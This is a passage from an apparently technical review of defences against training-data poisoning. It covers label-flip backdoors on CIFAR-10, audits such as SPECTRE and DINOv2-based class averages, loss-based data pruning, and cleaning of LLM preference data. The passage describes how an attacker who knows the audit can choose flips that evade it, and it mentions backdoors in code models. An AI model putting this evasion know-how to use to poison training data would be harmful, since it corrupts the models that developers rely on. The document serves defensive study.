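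The last row shows that features from a small classifier work almost perfectly when the labels are correct, which rules out the explanation that such features are unsuitable for this test. This row is only a control, because a developer who already had correct labels would not need an audit.

A developer could also look for labels that the poisoned model fits badly. This method had an AUROC of 0.757 on the same flips, but finding 90% of them would have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, compared with 2,082 for the class-average audit on DINOv2 features.

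The poisoned model's features are still useful to audits that ignore labels and look for an unusual subgroup within a class. For the dog flips, the clustering defence had an AUROC of 0.903 within the target class on the poisoned model's features, but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The subgroup exists in the poisoned model's features because that model, unlike DINOv2, has learned the backdoor.

### What happened after retraining

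Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and trained new models. The class-average audit in the table is the robust version, run on DINOv2 features. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
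| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, as Jha and colleagues had found, but only by deleting 20% of every class. It had to delete images from every class because its scores are comparable only within a class, and a real developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Of the 10,000 images it deleted, 8,555 had correct labels. The class-average audit deleted 6% of the data and did better.

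SPECTRE would be much more efficient if the developer knew the target class. It could then find 83% of the dog flips while also flagging 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is roughly as good as the class-average audit. That audit's advantage therefore depends partly on the developer not knowing the target class.

The class-average audit only partly stopped the attack on dogs and two other attacks. After the audit, the success rate was still 24.3% for the attack on dogs, 24.6% for cars labelled as trucks, and 24.4% for cats labelled as dogs. About six percentage points of the rate for dogs come from ordinary confusion of dogs with cats.

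These three pairs of classes are harder because their members can look alike. Dey and Islam counted the images in each source class for which at least half of the nearest neighbours belonged to the target class. An attacker could flip the labels of these images without the neighbour test flagging them. There were 265 such dogs, 82 such cats and 72 such cars, but no trucks that resembled deer this closely. The count did not predict how much of each attack would survive, since the three success rates were almost identical. The count may indicate whether an audit can stop an attack completely, but Dey and Islam tested only one pair with a count of zero.

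Running DINOv2 on all 50,000 images for the audit took about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier once, whereas SPECTRE requires training an extra classifier on the poisoned labels.

The method may work less well on unfamiliar data. DINOv2's features separate the CIFAR-10 classes very well without further training, probably because the encoder learned from similar pictures on the web. It might not group medical scans or satellite images as well. Dey and Islam used one dataset, one classifier design and one trigger that worked reliably.

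### When better detection does not give a safer model

Dey and Islam also ran Confident Learning on the DINOv2 features. For the dog flips, its AUROC was 0.959, slightly higher than the class-average audit's 0.951. But when both audits deleted the same number of images, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% after the class-average audit.

AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, while deletion affects only the few thousand ranked most suspicious. An audit can therefore rank most flipped images above most correct ones and still put too many correct ones among those deleted. Confident Learning also had the higher AUROC for the car flips, but not for the other two attacks. Dey and Islam report smaller reversals between similar audits, but these are less convincing because the success rate can vary by two or three points between training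 runs.

The results changed again when the attacker knew how the audit worked. Dey and Islam gave the attacker the encoder and the scoring code, and let it choose dog flips with low scores on the class-average audit. That audit had been the best against ordinary FLIP, but it found only 1.4% of these flips, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test was also harder to evade directly. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find 579 flips that got past the class-average audit but only five that got past the neighbour test.

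Avoiding detection also made the attack much less effective, because the most useful flips were often the most suspicious. When the developer deleted 5% of the data, these restricted attacks succeeded between 14% and 24% of the time. Deletion lowered the rate by only four or five points, so the attacks must have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no audit. Ordinary FLIP succeeded 94.7% of the time. A more capable attacker might lose less effectiveness, since this one could only choose among FLIP's flips, not compute new ones.

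Finding more of the flipped labels did not always help. Against the attacker who targeted the class-average audit, one audit found 45% of the flips and the other found 28%, but the attack's success rates after retraining were too close to tell apart, at 22.2% and 24.2% respectively.

### Choosing training examples without a trusted subset

Developers also discard data to save computing time. Many methods keep the examples with the largest losses, on the theory that a model learns most from difficult examples. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, show that this works badly when some labels are wrong. After they flipped 10% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, a model trained on a random quarter of the images was 81.8% accurate, while one trained on the quarter with the largest errors was 27.5% accurate.

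Here, a high AUROC is bad, because the developer keeps the highest-scoring examples instead of deleting them. If the developer keeps a share α of the data, and the AUROC for detecting wrong labels is at least

1 − α(1 − α),

then the examples kept are at least as contaminated as a random sample. For a quarter of the data, the limit is about 0.81. Every loss-based score that Horváth and colleagues measured in their main experiment was above 0.92.

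Their alternative does not require any trusted labels. They briefly train three small models on the contaminated data and rank all the examples by loss in each, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If r is an example's average rank, its score is

r(1 − r).

Examples with wrong labels are hard for all three models. An average rank of 0.05 or 0.95 gives a score of about 0.05, while a rank of 0.5 gives 0.25. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples therefore removes both the most suspicious and the easiest ones.

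The next table shows the results of flipping the labels of the 25% of CIFAR-10 images that most affected a separate model's training, then keeping a quarter of the dataset.

| Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2% | 74.7% |
| Largest errors | 86.6% | 9.4% |
| Labels the models favoured most strongly during training | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| Highest r(1 − r) | 3.6% | 85.9% |

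The r(1 − r) rule gave better results than the cleanest selection, despite letting in more wrong labels, because it kept more of the difficult, correctly labelled images. The cleanest selection consisted mostly of easy images, which help a model little in learning where one class ends and another begins. The r(1 − r) rule also beat training on the whole contaminated dataset, which gave 74.9%.

No selection rule was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 images, 40% of which human annotators had mislabelled, the rule that kept the most strongly favoured labels reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the r(1 − r) rule. On photographs of food, where many labels were ambiguous rather than plainly wrong, the r(1 − r) rule did 1.3 points worse than random selection.

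Horváth and colleagues did not test backdoors or attackers who knew the rule. An attacker who knew the rule could flip the labels on images of dogs that look like cats. These images would probably rank near the middle, so the rule would keep them.

### Deleting or relabelling

Relabelling keeps every example, but it gives a wrong label to each example that was flagged by mistake. Dey and Islam's best audit flagged 2,981 images in the truck attack, but the attacker had flipped only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the flagged images had correct labels. Dey and Islam did not test relabelling, but giving every flagged image the label of its best-matching class would have created about as many wrong labels as it corrected. The new errors might still do less harm than the attacker's carefully chosen ones, as happened when CoLAT improved a graph network while increasing the number of wrong labels.

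Both remedies can harm rare but correct examples. Suppose a dataset contains eight correctly labelled photographs of an unusual truck that looks like a car. Each has at most seven similar trucks among its 20 nearest neighbours, and the other 13 may all be cars. A neighbour test would then flag all eight, and the new model would learn nothing about this kind of truck, or learn that it is a car. Conversely, similar examples that share a false label can pass a neighbour test because their neighbours have the same label, as the altered copies of TikTok did.

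A person could check the flagged examples before deleting them. This is realistic for 3,000 photographs, which would take about four hours at five seconds each, but less so for specialised data such as malware.

### Text and preference data

Tests on language data have mostly dealt with ordinary errors, not attacks. One exception, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), applies spectral signatures to models of program code. The backdoors it examines worked every time, even when just 1% of the training data was corrupted.

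In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference labels on four public datasets, training Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version. The most successful method used six public reward models. It flagged a label if more than half of them scored the rejected reply higher, then either removed the pair or swapped its label. A separate reward model scored the trained models' replies.

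| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

For the five methods that came in both versions, removal gave the higher score in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Cleaning could also lower the score considerably. When the committee had to be unanimous before it removed a pair, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, about half the score without cleaning.

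A reward model scored the replies, and this may favour methods that choose data with reward models. In a separate comparison by GPT-4o, removal also beat swapping with the majority vote on all four datasets, though by only one or two percentage points on the first two. Nobody knew which of the original labels were wrong, so the experiment measures the effect of cleaning on the finished model but not how many errors each method found.

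Swapping can still be better than leaving the labels unchanged. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped every label that a model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. In both cases, training on the swapped labels gave better results than training on the originals. One of the datasets was Anthropic's, on which swapping also helped in Yeh and Li's test. The *RLTHF* comparison did not include removal, so it doesn't contradict Yeh and Li's finding that removal usually works better.

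Deletion has a cost even when it comes with a guarantee, as with Trim-K, which removes the preference pairs whose labels could do the most damage if swapped. Yang and colleagues calculated how far this can shift the average training gradient when every label is correct. The limit is

(K × s + sum of the removed pairs' scores)/N,

where s is the largest score among the pairs that remain. In the earlier example, a developer removed 50 of 1,000 pairs and s was 0.4. If the removed pairs had an average score of 0.6, the limit is 0.05, more than twice the limit of 0.021 on the harm from any swaps that remained. Both figures are worst cases.
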